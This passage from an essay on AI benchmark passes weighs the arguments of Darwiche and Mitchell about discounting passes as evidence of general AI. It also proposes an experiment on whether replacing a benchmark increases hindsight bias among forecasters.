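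But Knoop's launch-day claim about what a pass would signal implied a higher ratio. After Astra's result, the foundation stressed limits that its staff had known about when they built the games. That change fails the test for learning, though without earlier figures we can't tell whether anyone misremembered.

### The case for discounting a pass

Passing a benchmark may show that the task was easier than people thought. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) made this argument about neural networks. A neural network learns a function that turns inputs into outputs, and any behavior can in principle be described by such a function. Researchers were surprised that some tasks, such as recognizing certain kinds of objects in images, involve functions simple enough to learn from the available data. A system can do these tasks without an explicit model of the world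 or the ability to reason about it. Darwiche concluded that the successes of the time revealed more about the tasks than about neural networks.

His argument raises one term of the likelihood ratio, the probability of a pass when general AI is far off. This counts as learning because researchers did not know which tasks were simple in this way until they tried them.

Darwiche also used "moving the goalposts" in an unusual sense, to mean that AI researchers had lowered their standards rather than raised them. Early researchers compared machine translation with human translators and judged it by how far it fell short of perfect accuracy. On the web, a reader who knows no French is happy with a rough idea of what a page is about, so any accuracy above zero is useful. Darwiche thought the lower standard had been good for the field, but he objected to treating success by that standard as if it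 met the old one.

Some of his examples are now out of date. He asked whether deep learning systems could do as well on a science test as a competent middle-school student. Models have since scored close to the maximum on MMLU, which includes much harder science questions.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that benchmarks' names lead people to overestimate what passing them shows. She borrows the term "wishful mnemonic" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers misled themselves about what part of a program did by naming it "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see if they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

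Mitchell applies this to tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Such benchmarks test only limited versions of the skills they are named after, and models can often do well by learning shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Yet when models beat the human scores on that test, a headline announced that AI had outperformed people in understanding natural language. McDermott's advice would suit Humanity's Last Exam too, because a score of 74.2% on "G0034" would make people ask what the questions were.

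Mitchell also warns against what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any improvement on a narrow task is progress towards general AI. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell lists many failed predictions, including Herbert Simon's in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Given that history, it is reasonable to be wary of claims that a new score shows general AI is near.

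Her list selects famous failures, though, and forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low. These facts are compatible, because if people underestimated the chance that a model could pass a test without being general AI, models would pass tests earlier than expected and general AI would arrive later than expected.

### The case against discounting

Weak pieces of evidence can add up. Ten independent benchmark passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 4/3, have a combined ratio of about 18. If the same narrow trick explains all ten, they provide little more evidence than one pass. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the passes share such an explanation.

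That argument was more plausible in 2017, when a success usually came from a system built for one task. In 2026 a single model, GPT-6 Astra, came close to full marks on FrontierMath's hardest tier and, with OpenAI's memory features, on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A method that works on both research mathematics and unfamiliar games is not very narrow. Darwiche could still reply that both tasks turned out to be simpler than people believed, but each time he extended the argument to another kind of task, the tasks he called simple would include more of what people mean by intelligence.

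The monkey comparison has a similar weakness, because a critic can apply it to every advance until general AI exists. To avoid this, the critic has to name a result that would count as progress. Mitchell comes close when she writes that a machine that had learned something in the human sense should be able to use it in different contexts. Her standard is broad, but she published it before the 2026 results, so readers can compare those results with it.

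A forecaster may be right that passing a benchmark shows little about intelligence and still have a forecasting error to correct. Minerva's score on MATH, for example, was far above the forecast. A forecaster who dismisses that score as both inevitable and meaningless will see no reason to change how they forecast.

### Whether replacement adds to the bias

Fischhoff's main explanation of hindsight bias suggests how replacing a benchmark could make the bias worse. When people learn an outcome, they combine it with what they already know into a coherent story, and the reasons for expecting a different outcome seem less convincing. The makers of a successor benchmark supply part of such a story when they explain why the old test had become too easy. People also see the old scores less often once a benchmark is replaced, so they may forget them sooner.

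Replacing benchmarks could also reduce hindsight bias. Scores near zero on a new test may remind people that progress isn't automatic. Histories of replaced benchmarks, such as Lee's account of MMLU, also repeat the low early scores, which may help readers recall how difficult the test once seemed.

The hindsight experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers compared people who knew an outcome with people who didn't, or compared people's memories of their forecasts with the originals. They did not vary whether a harder test had replaced an old one, so they did not test whether replacement itself causes hindsight bias.

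A direct test would need people whose forecasts are on record, such as the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025. Researchers could have a random half read about SWE-bench Pro and the low scores models first got on it, and the rest read something equally long about SWE-bench Verified. They would then tell everyone that the best year-end score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and ask them to recall what they had predicted. If replacing a benchmark adds to hindsight bias, the first group's recalled forecasts should shift further from their recorded ones towards 80.9%. Many respondents will already have heard of SWE-bench Pro, which would make any difference between the groups harder to see.

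Even if everyone took part, an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations. Learning an outcome has an average effect of 0.39, and reading about a successor would probably add much less than that. Having the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 would take about 1,100 people in each group. Finding no difference among the survey's respondents would therefore not rule out a small one.

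To study the AI effect in the same way, researchers would also have to ask people, before any model achieved a high score, what such a score would mean. FrontierMath: Open Problems would suit this because most of its problems remain unsolved, so people can still say what they would conclude if a model solved one.
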